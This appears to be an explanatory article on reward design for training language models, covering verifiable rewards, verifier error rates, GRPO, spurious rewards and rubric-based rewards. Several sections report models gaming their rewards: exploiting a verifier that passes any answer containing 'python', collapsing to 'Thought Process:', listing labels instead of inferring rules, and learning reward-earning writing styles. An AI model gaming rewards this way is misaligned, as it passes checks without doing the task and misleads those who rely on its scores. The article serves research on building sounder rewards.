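# Reward models for verifiable and non-verifiable criteria, and why rubrics are used for implicit ones

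## What makes a criterion verifiable, and what makes it implicit?

Developers use reinforcement learning in the later stages of training a language model. The model writes answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. For some tasks, a program can compute the reward by comparing the answer with a known solution. For others, a second model has to estimate what a person would think of the answer. Which method is suitable depends on whether the criteria for a good answer can be checked mechanically and whether anyone has written them down.

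Take two requests. One is a problem from a mathematics competition, and its answer is 204. The other is "explain blockchain to my grandparents".

A program can score an answer to the competition problem by finding the final number in the text and comparing it with 204. The blockchain request has no reference answer to compare with. An explanation can be entirely accurate and still fail because the grandparents stopped following at "distributed ledger". *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a collection of paired answers for testing reward models, uses this request as an example of one where a good answer avoids jargon even though the request doesn't include that instruction. Someone has to notice the requirement, and then someone has to decide whether a given phrase is jargon for these readers.

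### Where the reward comes from

The model in training is called the policy. In classical reinforcement learning, a policy takes many actions in a row, and its environment returns rewards by fixed rules. For example, a thermostat might earn a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. The set-up for language models is usually simpler, in that the policy receives a request, writes one complete answer, and gets one reward for the whole answer. But no existing environment provides that reward, so developers have to build a source for it.

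Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) derives its reward indirectly from people's preferences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes four steps. Developers train a model to follow instructions, collect human judgments of which of two answers is better, fit a reward model to those judgments, and then train the policy to raise the reward model's scores. The reward model is usually also a language model, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number instead of text. It scores answers in place of people, who could never read every answer the policy writes in training.

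A human verdict records only which answer won, so fitting the reward model requires a rule that links scores to wins. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every answer a hidden positive strength and assumes that A beats B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. If each strength is e raised to the power of a score r, this becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

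The logistic function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training makes the recorded human choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. Because the predictions depend only on differences between scores, adding 100 to every score wouldn't change them. A score of 3.2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores. People would probably pick that answer over one with a score of 2, but it may not be correct or even good.

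*Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on an openly documented family of language models, introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The method kept the RLHF objective, including the penalty on the policy for drifting far from its starting point, but replaced the reward model with a verification function that returned 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The training set had 29,946 requests. About half were math problems, for which a program compared the extracted answer with the known one. The rest were instructions with constraints, and each type of constraint had its own small checking program.

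Either kind of reward can feed the same training algorithm, commonly Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each request, the policy writes a group of answers. The algorithm takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's mean, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive result more probable and answers with a negative result less probable, within limits on how far one update can go. Suppose the policy tries the competition problem eight times and reaches the correct answer, 204, twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that GRPO estimates the baseline it subtracts from the group's own scores, whereas older methods use a second network, typically as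 large as the policy. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that group. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that when all or none of the samples solve the problem, every result is zero. Similarly, if all eight explanations of blockchain are full of jargon, a fixed penalty for jargon lowers all eight rewards equally, and subtracting the mean removes its effect.

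For requests like the blockchain one, many developers now use a judge and a rubric instead of a single fitted score. A judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to assess answers. A rubric is a written list of criteria for one request or a class of requests, usually weighted and phrased as yes/no questions. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to educational measurement in their survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), developers currently use RLVR where a machine can check correctness, and for open-ended tasks they use a judge to assess each criterion and a formula to combine the verdicts into one number. Papers often call both the program and the judge a "verifier", but because the two fail in very different ways, "rule verifier" here means a program and "judge" means a language model.

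### Checkable is one thing, stated is another

A criterion is verifiable if a fixed procedure, such as an answer match, a test suite or a proof checker, can settle it without anyone's judgement. A criterion is implicit if the request doesn't state it but a good answer must meet it. The literature often conflates the two. For example, *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) describes the criteria for creative writing and instruction following as "implicit and subjective", yet instruction following supplied half of the verifiable requests in *Tulu 3*. Each description fits some instructions. A program can check "use no commas", while "sound like a friend" takes judgement, so a single label for the whole domain hides the difference.

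| | A fixed procedure can check it | It needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **The request states it** | "List three reasons" | "Make it moving" |
| **The request leaves it unstated** | Requested code must compile | A resignation letter should have a courteous tone |

A program can count the items in a list of reasons, but it takes a reader to judge whether each item really is a reason. People who ask for code don't add that it should compile, though a compiler can quickly check that it does. Training pipelines also contain requirements that are unstated but checkable. *Tulu 3* gave a reward of −10 to any answer that broke off before its end marker, which no user would think to forbid. "Make it moving" is an explicit request, yet no program can decide whether a eulogy is moving.

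Still, implicit criteria tend to be harder to verify. Stating a requirement exactly makes it much easier to check, whereas much of what people leave out concerns audience, tone and convention. Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues (2025), whose *EvalAgent* system turns expert advice from the web into criteria, offer two explanations for the omissions. Some users don't know the craft well enough to name the requirement. For example, someone who asks for a draft of an academic talk may not realise that it should focus on big-picture questions. Others know the requirement but leave it out to save time or because it seems like common knowledge.

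Their definition of "implicit" is a little narrower than "unstated". It covers only criteria specific to the request, and it counts unstated but extremely obvious demands, such as staying on topic, as explicit. Code that compiles would probably count as explicit too. But obviousness comes in degrees. The human-written criteria in their data shared only about a fifth of their wording with the requests, yet annotators gave them an average of 0.73 for obviousness, on a scale where 1 means that every criterion was obvious. Word overlap is a crude measure, since a paraphrase of the request would count as unstated, but the gap suggests that many unstated criteria are obvious to other people. "Unstated" is easier to apply because it depends on the text of the request and not on who is reading it.

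Writing down an unstated criterion moves it to the upper row of the table but leaves it in the same column. For example, a rubric for the blockchain request might include the question "Does the answer avoid technical jargon?" The criterion is now explicit, but answering the question still takes a judge. This is easy to miss because rubric papers use "verifiable" more loosely. Chen and colleagues list verifiability among the defining properties of a rubric, and mean that its criteria allow independent and reproducible evaluation. A judge can meet that standard by returning the same verdict every time, even if the verdict is wrong.

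### Why some criteria resist checking

One obstacle to verification is the lack of a reference answer. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines non-verifiable domains as those where nobody can validate a response directly against ground truth. The competition's organisers published the answer 204, but there is no published answer for how to explain blockchain to two particular grandparents. Paying an expert to write a model answer can sometimes solve this.

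A reference answer is less useful for grading when many different answers are good. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on medical and scientific questions in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and observe that answers in a field like healthcare may vary in tone, completeness or relevance to safety. A program that required a match with the reference would reject good answers that differed from it. A machine can still check varied answers if it can test for what the good ones have in common. For example, many different programs sort a list correctly, and one test suite can accept them all. Automatic checking fails when nobody can write the common feature as a test that a machine can run.

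Disagreement among competent people is harder to fix, because a better reference or a better program doesn't remove it. It persists even when the criteria are written down. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared three leading language models with human graders on medical and scientific rubrics, where each criterion was either met or not met. The models scored 79.4 to 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement on which 100 is perfect. Those scores were within the range that two earlier benchmarks had reported for agreement between human graders. A model can therefore agree with people about as well as they agree with each other and still fall well short of 100, because people don't all give the same verdict.

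One way to handle disputed criteria is to remove them. In Zhang and colleagues' dataset, two annotators independently drafted criteria for each request. A senior reviewer then merged the drafts, keeping the criteria that had consensus and removing any that were subjective or ambiguous. This makes the test cleaner, but the rubric then covers only the part of quality that people agree on.

### The tools matter as well as the criterion

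Whether a criterion is verifiable depends on the available means of checking as well as on the criterion itself. A proof checker can check a mathematical argument written in a formal proof language, but the same argument in ordinary English needs a competent mathematician. Even the competition problem, about as clear a case as exists, depends on a program that can find the answer in the text. *Tulu 3* reports that models often ignored the required answer format, so its developers wrote an extractor that looks for the answer in three different ways. Switching to it from a single format sometimes raised reported scores by up to 10 points, although the standard was still a correct final answer and the models had learned no new mathematics.

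Tests of code can make the opposite error and accept faulty programs. HumanEval+ adds tests to HumanEval, a set of programming problems. With ten attempts at each problem, the larger of two *Tulu 3* models in one comparison solved 92.4% of the problems under the original tests and 88.0% under the stricter ones. The original tests had presumably accepted some faulty programs. A rule verifier can reject good answers and accept bad ones even though it only applies fixed rules.

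Verifiability is a property of individual criteria, so one request can mix verifiable and non-verifiable ones. For "Write a moving eulogy of at most 200 words", a word count can check the length, but a reader has to judge whether the eulogy is moving. Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback, which *Eat Your Precision* (2026) summarises, handles such mixtures by using language-model graders alongside specialised checking programs. Gunjal and colleagues treat RLVR as a special case of rubric-based training, with a rubric of exactly one criterion. This is mathematically correct, but it ignores that the competition problem is graded by comparing two numbers, while most rubrics rely on a judge whose mistakes the policy can learn to exploit.

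### Three meanings of "implicit"

The word "implicit" has three meanings in this literature. Most often it describes criteria that the request doesn't state, as in the table above. Chen and colleagues have a category for these called "implicit-expectation" rubrics, which cover standards that users expect but don't mention.

Mahmoud and colleagues apply the word "implicit" to answers. In a failure they call "implicit-as-explicit", a judge credits an answer with something that isn't in it. Suppose a rubric for the blockchain request requires the answer to explain that nobody can alter old entries unnoticed. The answer says only that blockchain is "very secure", but the judge infers the rest and marks the criterion as met. The criterion is fully written down, but the explanation is missing from the answer. This failure accounted for about a third of the wrongly credited criteria in their training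 runs.

Gunjal and colleagues use "implicit" to describe how a judge combines criteria into a score. In their "implicit aggregation", the judge receives the whole written rubric and returns a single score from 1 to 10, deciding for itself how to weigh the criteria. In "explicit aggregation", the judge evaluates each criterion separately and a formula combines the results. "Implicit aggregation" is still used in this sense, for instance in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). A good result for this method is evidence about how the judge combines the criteria in a rubric, not about whether the rubric includes what the user left unsaid.

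## When can a model be trained on outcomes alone?

A developer can train a policy on outcomes alone when the reference answer is trustworthy, the check is practical to run on every answer, few wrong answers pass, and the policy already succeeds some of the time. Competition mathematics often meets all four conditions. Many other tasks fail at least one, and the damage depends on the kind of check and the kind of mistakes it makes.

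### Kinds of outcome check

The simplest check compares the text of the final answer with a reference. This rejects "0.5" when the reference is "1/2", so rule verifiers usually also allow numerical tolerances and use algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal. They still miss many equivalent answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that at least 99% of the mathematical answers rule verifiers pass are right, but that they pass only 86 to 93% of the right answers. On general science questions, where the reference might be "sodium chloride" and the answer "NaCl", they pass 35 to 58% of the right answers. Settings also make a large difference, with four configurations of widely used verifiers accepting between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms.

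Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. They cover only the inputs someone thought to include, so when they are wrong, they tend to pass incorrect programs, as the original HumanEval tests did. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, an automated attacker searched for incorrect patches that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. It found such patches for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. When a language model wrote extra tests to close these gaps, 61.9% of its attempts were defective and rejected the reference patch.

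A proof checker such as Lean can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody has to translate the original problem into that statement. If the translation includes contradictory assumptions, a valid proof does not show that the original problem has been solved. An audit of five Lean benchmarks reported 4,833 findings, including vacuous statements that were too easy to prove and faulty ones that were unprovable.

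When answers vary too much for rules to check, developers can give a judge the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and ask whether the two answers agree. A judge can recognise a paraphrase, but it also passes more wrong answers than rules do. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one judge passed 33.6% of the wrong answers and failed 16.2% of the right ones. A rule verifier on the same problems passed no wrong answers and failed 10.4% of the right ones.

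When a reference answer is wrong, any check that relies on it can reward the wrong answer. One study in the survey replaced correct training labels with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A better verifier can't fix this, because it would still compare answers with the wrong reference.

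A judge's use of computing power matters because training involves an enormous number of answers, and a judge that writes out its reasoning can use as much as the policy did. A common compromise is to run a rule verifier first and then run a judge only on the answers the verifier rejects. One such system, TinyV, raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer.

### How accurate are judges with a reference?

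*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measures how well verifiers decide whether an answer matches a reference. Its reasoning questions come from 41 sources and its answers from 22 models, and at least two people labelled each answer. The standard set has 1,000 questions, divided equally among those with numeric, expression, multiple-choice and short-text answers. Each question comes with one right and one wrong answer, so guessing scores 50%. A harder set contains 1,000 answers on which five strong judges split three to two.

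These are some of the accuracies in the 2026 version of the results, in per cent. The last row is a simple baseline calculated from the make-up of the two sets.

| Verifier | Standard set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, a general model | 95.85 | 87.9 |
| CompassVerifier-32B, trained for checking | 92.55 | 87.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, a general model | 83.25 | 54.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, a small general model | 60.95 | 33.9 |
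| math-verify, a rule verifier | 66.95 | 76.0 |
| Failing every answer | 50.0 | 70.9 |

Math-verify's average covers a wide range of scores, from 85.6% on numbers to 51.6% on short text. Its score on the hard set is respectable, but only 291 of those 1,000 answers are right, which favors a strict verifier. The hard set is also unfair to Llama-3.3-70B, one of the five judges whose disagreements defined it. At most three of the five can have been right about any answer, so their scores were bound to be low.

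Removing the reference lowered the accuracy of most judges by 5 to 19 points. For example, Qwen3-32B fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. Without a reference, the judge has to work out the answer itself, so its errors are likely to be on problems that are also hard for the policy.

Yan and colleagues also trained a small policy with different verifiers as the reward. Judges with at least 92% accuracy on the standard set improved the policy, while those at or below 81% made it worse than before training. But a more accurate verifier doesn't always improve training much. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, a family of trained judges, classifies answers far more accurately than math-verify, yet using it as the training reward improved results by only 0.8 points over math-verify.

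### The arithmetic of an imperfect check

Suppose that a wrong answer passes with chance a and a right answer fails with chance b, and that passing earns a reward of 1 and failing 0. A right answer then has an expected reward of 1 − b, and a wrong one has an expected reward of a. The advantage of being right is

(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b.

With a = 5% and b = 10%, the advantage is 0.85. A perfect check has an advantage of 1, and a coin flip has an advantage of 0. A negative advantage means wrong answers pass more often than right ones.

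Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how this quantity affects training with GRPO. In the simplest version of their model, every answer is either right or wrong. If s is the share of right answers, σ the standard deviation of the rewards and η the learning rate, then s changes over time as

ds/dt = η × (1 − a − b)/σ × s²(1 − s)².

Only the advantage can be negative, so its sign determines whether the policy improves or gets worse. In an experiment that corrupted the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python, accuracy rose when the advantage was positive and fell when it was negative. In the idealised model, a positive advantage below 1 only slows learning, and the policy eventually gets as good as it would with clean rewards. But real training runs are finite, and at an advantage of 0.3 the policy finished with a score of 16.0 when most errors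 were false failures and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

The equation also shows why the policy must sometimes succeed. When s is zero, nothing changes, however good the check is, just as nothing changes when every answer in a group fails.

A low success rate causes trouble even when it is above zero. Take 1,000 answers from a policy that solves 20% of its problems, with a = 5% and b = 10% as before. The check passes 180 of the 200 right answers and 40 of the 800 wrong ones, so 180 of the 220 passed answers, or 82%, are right. If the policy solves only 2%, the check passes 18 of the 20 right answers and 49 of the 980 wrong ones, so only 27% of the passed answers are right. The check's error rates are the same in both cases, but a larger share of the policy's answers are wrong in the second.

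Training should still improve the policy when only 2% of answers are right, because a right answer has a 90% chance of a reward and a wrong one has a 5% chance. By the equation above, the improvement would be about 40 times slower than at 20%. Most of that slowdown would occur even with a perfect check, which would still leave training about 23 times slower. The 27% matters more to someone who collects the passed answers as examples for another model to imitate, since nearly three quarters of them would be wrong.

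### Mistakes that a policy can learn to cause

The calculation assumes that a wrong answer's chance of passing doesn't depend on how it is written. When that is true, training tolerates many grading errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and inverted all the test results for some groups of answers. Inverting 20% of the groups left the average validation reward within 1 point of clean training, although the confidence interval allowed for a loss of up to 2.9 points. Inverting a group reverses every update from it, so if a fraction p of groups is inverted, the average update is (1 − 2p) times the clean one. At 20%, the average update is 60% as large and in the same direction.

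Judges' mistakes are less random. When the same researchers had a judge predict the test results instead of running the tests, a 30-billion-parameter judge produced a policy with a best reward of 0.871, compared with 0.900 when the tests were run. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best reward was 0.704. Each judge had only one run, and the two differed in both how often they erred and what kinds of errors they made, so the comparison can't separate the effects of error rate and error type.

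False passes are dangerous when the policy can cause them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which the verifier passed any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy was 0.6% after training with this verifier, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate one. Few answers contain the word before training, so the false-pass rate measured then would be low. But an answer that includes the word always earns the full reward, even if the arithmetic is wrong. When the word earned a pass only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it.

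Similar things happen with faults that nobody planted. In another study from the survey, a judge tended to pass answers that began with the kind of phrase that introduces reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the policy's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, reward increases while correctness declines. It also shows that the data available during training are generally insufficient to reveal the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The paper's remedy is to add separate audits of correctness. In practice, somebody has to check a sample of the policy's current answers with a more reliable method than the one that provides the reward.

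### What the final answer leaves out

A policy can reach 204, the correct answer to the competition problem from the previous section, by making two errors that cancel out. A reward that checks only the final answer scores this solution the same as a sound one, and training makes the whole text more probable, including the faulty steps. Whether this counts as a false pass depends on the purpose of the reward. The errors don't matter to someone who needs only the number, but a student who reads the solution learns bad mathematics.

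In one benchmark in the survey, models must infer a general rule from examples, but the verifier checks only whether the rule labels those examples correctly. Models trained with RLVR learned to pass by listing the correct label for each example instead of finding a rule. One model did this on as many as 74% of the hard tasks.

Developers can score the individual steps of a solution with a process reward model, but this brings back the problems of learned judgement. Researchers trained a policy against one such model, and 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when they rephrased the policy's solutions. Much of what the policy had learned was evidently a writing style that earned higher scores.

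### Gains from random rewards

Even a large improvement on a test doesn't show that the policy learned anything about correctness from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with a series of increasingly poor rewards. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points, rewarding answers that matched a particular wrong answer added 24.1, and rewarding each answer with 50% probability, regardless of its content, added 21.4. A random reward like this has a = b = 50% and an advantage of zero, so the model of Rad and colleagues predicts no systematic improvement.

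The researchers partly explain this by the model's habit of writing Python code as it reasoned, although it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even with spurious rewards. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how much one update can change the model. Clipping can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, even if the rewards contain no information, and this model's tendency to write code happened to be useful.

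The gains didn't generalize well to other models or newer problems. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the same spurious rewards. On the 2025 AIME, which was written after the models' knowledge cutoff, rewards other than the correct answers changed the Qwen model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

A simpler explanation for that last result is that the model had already seen the older test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 3.8%. On a benchmark the models had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues for memorisation and identifies layers that seem to trigger it. However, it assumes part of its conclusion by counting questions as leaked if the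 model got them wrong before training and right afterwards.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. It reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family, and finds the bias from clipping too small to act as a learning signal. It argues that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's outputs are. Gupta and Joshi regard the cause as unsettled because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. Memorisation seems the strongest explanation for MATH-500, because it also predicts the weak results on newer problems, but it doesn't explain gains in models that hadn't memorised the test.

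Whatever the cause, an experiment on an outcome reward needs a random reward as a control, tests newer than the model, and more than one model family. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

### Does outcome training carry over to conversation?

Models trained with RLVR and models trained with RLHF usually differ in their prompts as well as their rewards, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the reward. That requires holding the rest of the training fixed.

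In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the reward separately. Every run used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and made 15 passes through 5,000 prompts. The prompts came from competition mathematics, a collection of web questions mostly about science and engineering, or open-ended chat. The reward came from either a verifier or an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The verifier was a rule-based program for mathematics and a small judge with a reference for web questions. The reward model was trained on human preferences and scored whole answers without a reference.

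The main experiments started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without instruction training. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the policy's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, with a correction for length. All figures are percentages.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Rule verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 |
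| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | Judge with reference | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on chat with a reward model did about as well on MATH500 as training on mathematics with a rule verifier. The scores differed by 0.6 points, or three problems out of 500, even though only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. In Python coding, the two runs scored 82.3% and 82.9% on HumanEval, but the chat run was almost 5 points behind on MBPP. The run trained with the rule verifier also scored slightly higher on recent AIME exams, at 14.3% against 11.7%, so checking answers may still help on the hardest problems.

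The chat scores depended far more on the training. Replacing the rule verifier with the reward model on mathematics prompts added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, and changing the prompts from mathematics to chat added another 26.9. On web questions, the same replacement added 12.7 points. The reward model seems to help most when answers can differ in more than their final result. The chat prompts have no reference answers, so there was no run that paired them with a verifier, and the experiment can't completely separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the prompts.

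Outcome training also improved conversation, with the rule verifier raising the AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.3% to 29.9%. Much of that gain may be basic competence at answering. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, a quarter of the base model's answers ran on until they hit the length limit, compared with 3.2% after training with the rule verifier. The runs on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already had instruction training, support this reading. The rule verifier raised its AlpacaEval 2 score only from 20.8% to 23.3%, while training on chat prompts with the reward model raised it to 35.1%.

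The chat advantage also appeared in Qwen3-8B-Base, where the two runs scored 35.6% and 63.6%. But language models assigned all the chat scores. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge instead of Qwen2-72B, the 4B scores fell to 8.9% and 21.9%. The order stayed the same, but the gap shrank from 31 points to 13. Longer answers explain only part of the advantage, since it remained on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting. A reward model and a judge could still share preferences that people don't have, and only human ratings could rule that out.

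The mathematics result calls for even more caution, because Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may encode aspects of correctness and good reasoning. If so, the chat run did receive information about correctness, through the reward model instead of an answer key. It might also have needed very little of that information, since the MATH500 score had already reached 76.4% with only 1,000 chat prompts. None of the runs used random rewards, which would have shown how much improvement came from training without a meaningful reward. Leaked problems can't explain all of the improvement, since the trained models also did better on their first attempts at the 2026 AIME, which took place after the base model's release. But the reported drop in reasoning errors on MATH500, from 26.6% to about 20%, is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers counted endlessly repeated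 text as a reasoning error.

The policies in the study had at most 8 billion parameters and answered in a single turn with extended thinking switched off. The training runs capped each answer at 3,072 tokens. Outcome rewards might have a bigger advantage when a model works on a hard problem for much longer, because the reward model may then be unable to follow a correct solution well enough to recognise it.

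## How does a rubric turn unstated criteria into a reward?

A rubric replaces the broad question "is this a good answer?" with several narrow ones, such as "does it avoid technical jargon?" Somebody writes the criteria and gives each one a weight. A judge then decides which criteria the answer meets, and a formula combines the verdicts into one number, the reward. The hope is that judges answer narrow questions more reliably than broad ones.

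### Where the criteria come from

The most direct way to get rubric criteria is to have experts write them. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that each conversation has its own rubric of weighted criteria, each of which an answer either passes or fails. Few developers can afford to have experts write rubrics for a whole training set.

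Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question from a reference answer. Some references contribute more than others. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 mEq, but the reference recommends about 150 for safety, and the rubric makes that dose essential. Without the reference, the model might well have required 780. Another question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and its reference is a single sentence naming ethanol. Most of that rubric's seven criteria must come from the question and the model's own knowledge of chemistry. References still seem to help on average, since policies trained on rubrics from the same model scored 35.9% on HealthBench questions when the rubrics were written with references and 32.4% when they were written without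 them.

A model can also write a checklist from the request alone, although it may then just repeat the request as a list. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), which introduced Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback, compared this with a method that first collects answers of varying quality and then has a model list the ways they could fail. In a manual comparison on 50 requests, the researchers preferred the failure-based checklist 56% of the time and the direct one 38%. The failure-based checklist scored 90 against 68 on whether each item covered a single aspect of quality. The researchers also found it more complete, but GPT-4o's ratings of checklists for all 500 requests contradicted this. Using weak answers seems to produce more focused checklist items, but it may not reveal more of the criteria users leave unstated.

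*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues) also tells the model which answer was preferred. Its method, contrastive rubric generation, prompts the model for criteria that explain the preference and sorts them into hard rules, which the request states, and principles, which describe broader qualities of a good answer. In one example, the request is to make "I was delighted to hear from you" negative. The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". Both follow the hard rule of using the negative form, but only the preferred answer follows the principles, which require keeping the sentence's intent and key components.

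The same model then compares the answers again using the rubric. If there are only two answers, Liu and colleagues keep the rubric only when the model picks the known winner. A rubric can pass this test by reproducing the preference without giving the real reason for it. For example, if the winner happened to be longer, "covers the topic in depth" could pass even if nobody cared about depth. Existing reward models chose the winners for the science and medical questions, so the rubrics may inherit those models' preferences.

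When a new answer needs a score, no one yet knows which answer is preferred, so Liu and colleagues train a second model to write similar rubrics from the request alone and a judge to apply them. Together, the two 8-billion-parameter models averaged 70.1 on a set of reward-model benchmarks, compared with 57.7 for the model prompted to do both jobs without this training. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better rubrics and how much from a better judge.

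### From verdicts to a number

Gunjal and colleagues combine the verdicts with a weighted average:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. The model that writes the rubric labels each criterion, and the labels set the weights: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a pitfall. A pitfall criterion describes a mistake to avoid, and it has to be worded so that an answer meets it by avoiding the mistake, as in "the answer avoids investment advice". If it were worded "the answer gives investment advice", the weight of +0.9 would reward the mistake.

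With a single checkable criterion, the formula reduces to r = c, the RLVR reward. The blockchain request needs several criteria. Suppose the policy writes three explanations, each of which fails one criterion.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Free of jargon | 1.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uses an everyday analogy | 0.7 | No | Yes | Yes |
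| Avoids investment advice | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 2.9/3.6 = 0.81 | 2.6/3.6 = 0.72 | 2.6/3.6 = 0.72 |
| After GRPO | | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.04. GRPO's scaling preserves only the relative spacing of the rewards. If A had also included an analogy and scored a perfect 1, the last row would be the same.

The criterion about investment advice has no effect here because all three answers meet it. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found that 52% to 81% of criteria, depending on the dataset and policy, likewise had the same verdict for every answer in a group.

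The tie between B and C is a more serious problem, because training discourages both equally even though B would only confuse the grandparents and C would leave them believing something false. Raising the weight on accuracy would break the tie, but an inaccurate answer could still make up the lost points by meeting enough other criteria.

### Separate verdicts or one overall score

In implicit aggregation, the judge gives one score for the whole rubric without using fixed weights. The judge can then mark C down heavily because a false explanation is worth little, however readable it is. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall training results with this approach.

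The disadvantage of combining criteria into a single score is that the score gives little information about any one of them. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) analyses the case where a judge picks the better of two answers. If the rubric has K equally weighted criteria, an overall verdict carries on the order of 1/K² as much information about one criterion as a verdict on that criterion alone. With four criteria, that is roughly a sixteenth. A developer who sees a low score also can't tell whether the answer was false or just full of jargon.

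Judging each criterion separately can also be more accurate. *RubricEval* (2026) found that judges did better with one criterion per call than with a whole checklist, and suggests that they miss items when checking many at once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) judges criteria separately to avoid halo effects, in which a good impression of one quality raises the scores for others. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that when judges scored several criteria in one prompt, the order of the criteria significantly affected the scores in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion.

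Judging each criterion separately takes one call per criterion for every answer. It also prevents the judge from weighing a failure on one criterion against a success on another, which *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, treats as an advantage. That trade-off then has to be built into the formula that combines the judgments, and a weighted sum handles it badly when one failure ruins the whole answer.

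### Vetoes, groups and dependencies

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this weakness before any training. The researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the weighted sum changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, so an answer with both changes could score higher than the original.

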